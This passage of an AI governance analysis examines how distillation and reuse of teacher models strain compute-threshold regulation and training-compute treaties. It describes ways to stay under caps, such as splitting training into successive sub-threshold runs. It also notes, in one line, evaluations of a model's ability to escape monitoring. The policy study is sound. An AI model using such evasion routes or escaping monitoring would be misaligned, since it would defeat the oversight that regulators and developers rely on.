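The evidence for a tenfold saving is thin, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings. They cite two student models: Orca, an early one that used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA, which used a fiftieth of its teacher's. But those figures compare the compute of models that may differ in capability. In their plot comparing models at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They also cite work on reinforcement learning in which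 reusing an earlier agent cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match that agent, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it.

Lowering the threshold tenfold for models trained on a teacher's outputs would also let a small amount of fine-tuning determine whether a model is regulated. The Qwen base model behind s1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the ordinary threshold of 10^25 but above the reduced one of 10^24. About $14 of fine-tuning on 1,000 teacher-written answers would therefore bring it under the rules. The reduced threshold would be the same whether the teacher was a weak model or a frontier one.

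At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP, and judged that regulators could manage that number. They also warned that the number could rise quickly, because a team of six people had built Orca. Both options would therefore need a minimum to exclude small projects, such as the $5 million of compute in New York's original distillation clause.

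Regulators could apply rules to companies instead of individual models, so they wouldn't have to decide where one model ends and another begins. Once a company has trained any model above the compute threshold, its duties could extend to every capable model it releases. Casper and colleagues mention this option for closely related models, and Epoch AI suggests organisation-level rules as one way around unclear definitions of compute.

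Companies would need a way to report how they use their compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular disclosures that an independent auditor checks. Their example company devotes 64% of its compute to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. They would then cap the research share to slow AI development. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

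Whether this works would depend on how such research is defined. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still limits progress after companies relabel their activities. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. On that principle, running a teacher model to generate training data should count, whichever student model is trained on it.

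Company-level rules work well for internal distillation, where the same company owns both models, but poorly for a start-up that buys or downloads a teacher model's text. The start-up may have only one model and a modest amount of compute, so it would stay outside the rules unless they also covered the student model itself.

Testing a student's capabilities avoids the question of inheritance, because its score reflects what it learned from any source. Running the tests can take very little compute. If the student in the worked example answered 10,000 questions at 7,300 tokens each, it would use about 4.4 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 0.0002% of its own training compute. Tests with real software and long tasks would take more compute, and they need skilled people to design and supervise them.

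The larger problem is knowing what to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Tests also have to wait until after training, and a regulator with thousands of student models has to decide which to test thoroughly.

According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes to evaluate a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures on how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. These measures suit a frontier developer better than an outside company that distils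 the developer's models.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pre-training loss. Such a limit would avoid part of the inheritance problem, because learning from a teacher's probabilities would lower a base model's loss even if its training used little compute. But the limit would not cover anything a developer added later through reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

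The teacher's status seems the most useful of these signals for deciding which students to examine. A developer could report its principal teachers and base models, and a regulator could test students above a modest size whose ancestors were over the threshold. A student would take on heavier duties only if the tests showed that it had inherited enough capability to justify them. This approach needs neither an exact total nor an exchange rate, but it still depends on developers reporting their teachers honestly.

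### Treaties that cap training compute

Miscounting compute matters more when a threshold prohibits training runs than when it leads to paperwork and tests. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers such a prohibition, based on a draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025. Countries would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes AI more capable. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

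According to Barnett, the cap works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if models trained below the cap are not dangerous. Reusing a strong model can undermine both conditions. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run, repeating R1-Zero's training on DeepSeek-V3 would use about a thirtieth of the limit, and training an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens of stored teacher probabilities would use about a twentieth. A developer could also train the same weights in ten successive runs, each just below the cap, and use nearly 10^25 FLOP in all.

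The treaty could prevent this by counting inherited compute. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is over the limit, so any further training of it would be illegal, including training to make it safer. Inspectors would struggle to enforce such a ban on small clusters. Training s1 took 16 chips for 26 minutes, and a monitor that only adds up operations would not reveal which weights a developer had started from.

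A cap that ignored inheritance would still be useful, because it would prevent companies from using very large runs to create stronger teachers, leaving students with less to learn from. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for slowing American companies, which would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil. The cap would not strictly limit the capability of derivatives, because reinforcement learning can take a derivative well beyond its base without any teacher.

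The cap therefore has to be in place before a dangerous teacher model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few chips can run it. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor how people use chips to run models, which is much harder than monitoring training. They would also have to do this to stop distillation, because running the teacher is enough to generate the student's training text.

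Deleting the teacher would not solve the problem either. The weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If the weights are public, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running the model. The text a teacher generates is even easier to keep. At about four characters per token, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would fit into about 17 gigabytes, and they would remain useful even if every copy of R1 disappeared.

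backslashN calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because dangerous models may need less compute than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10^26.

If he is right, a cap of 10^24 would leave a hundredfold margin below a model of that level. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Without the treaty's research restrictions, the margin would last about four years at the slower rate and just over one year at the faster. If distillation saved a further factor of ten, Pistillo and Villalobos's upper figure, the margin would last about two years at the slower rate and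 seven months at the faster. Only developers with access to a teacher of that strength could make that saving, so keeping its weights and outputs out of circulation would matter as much as the cap.
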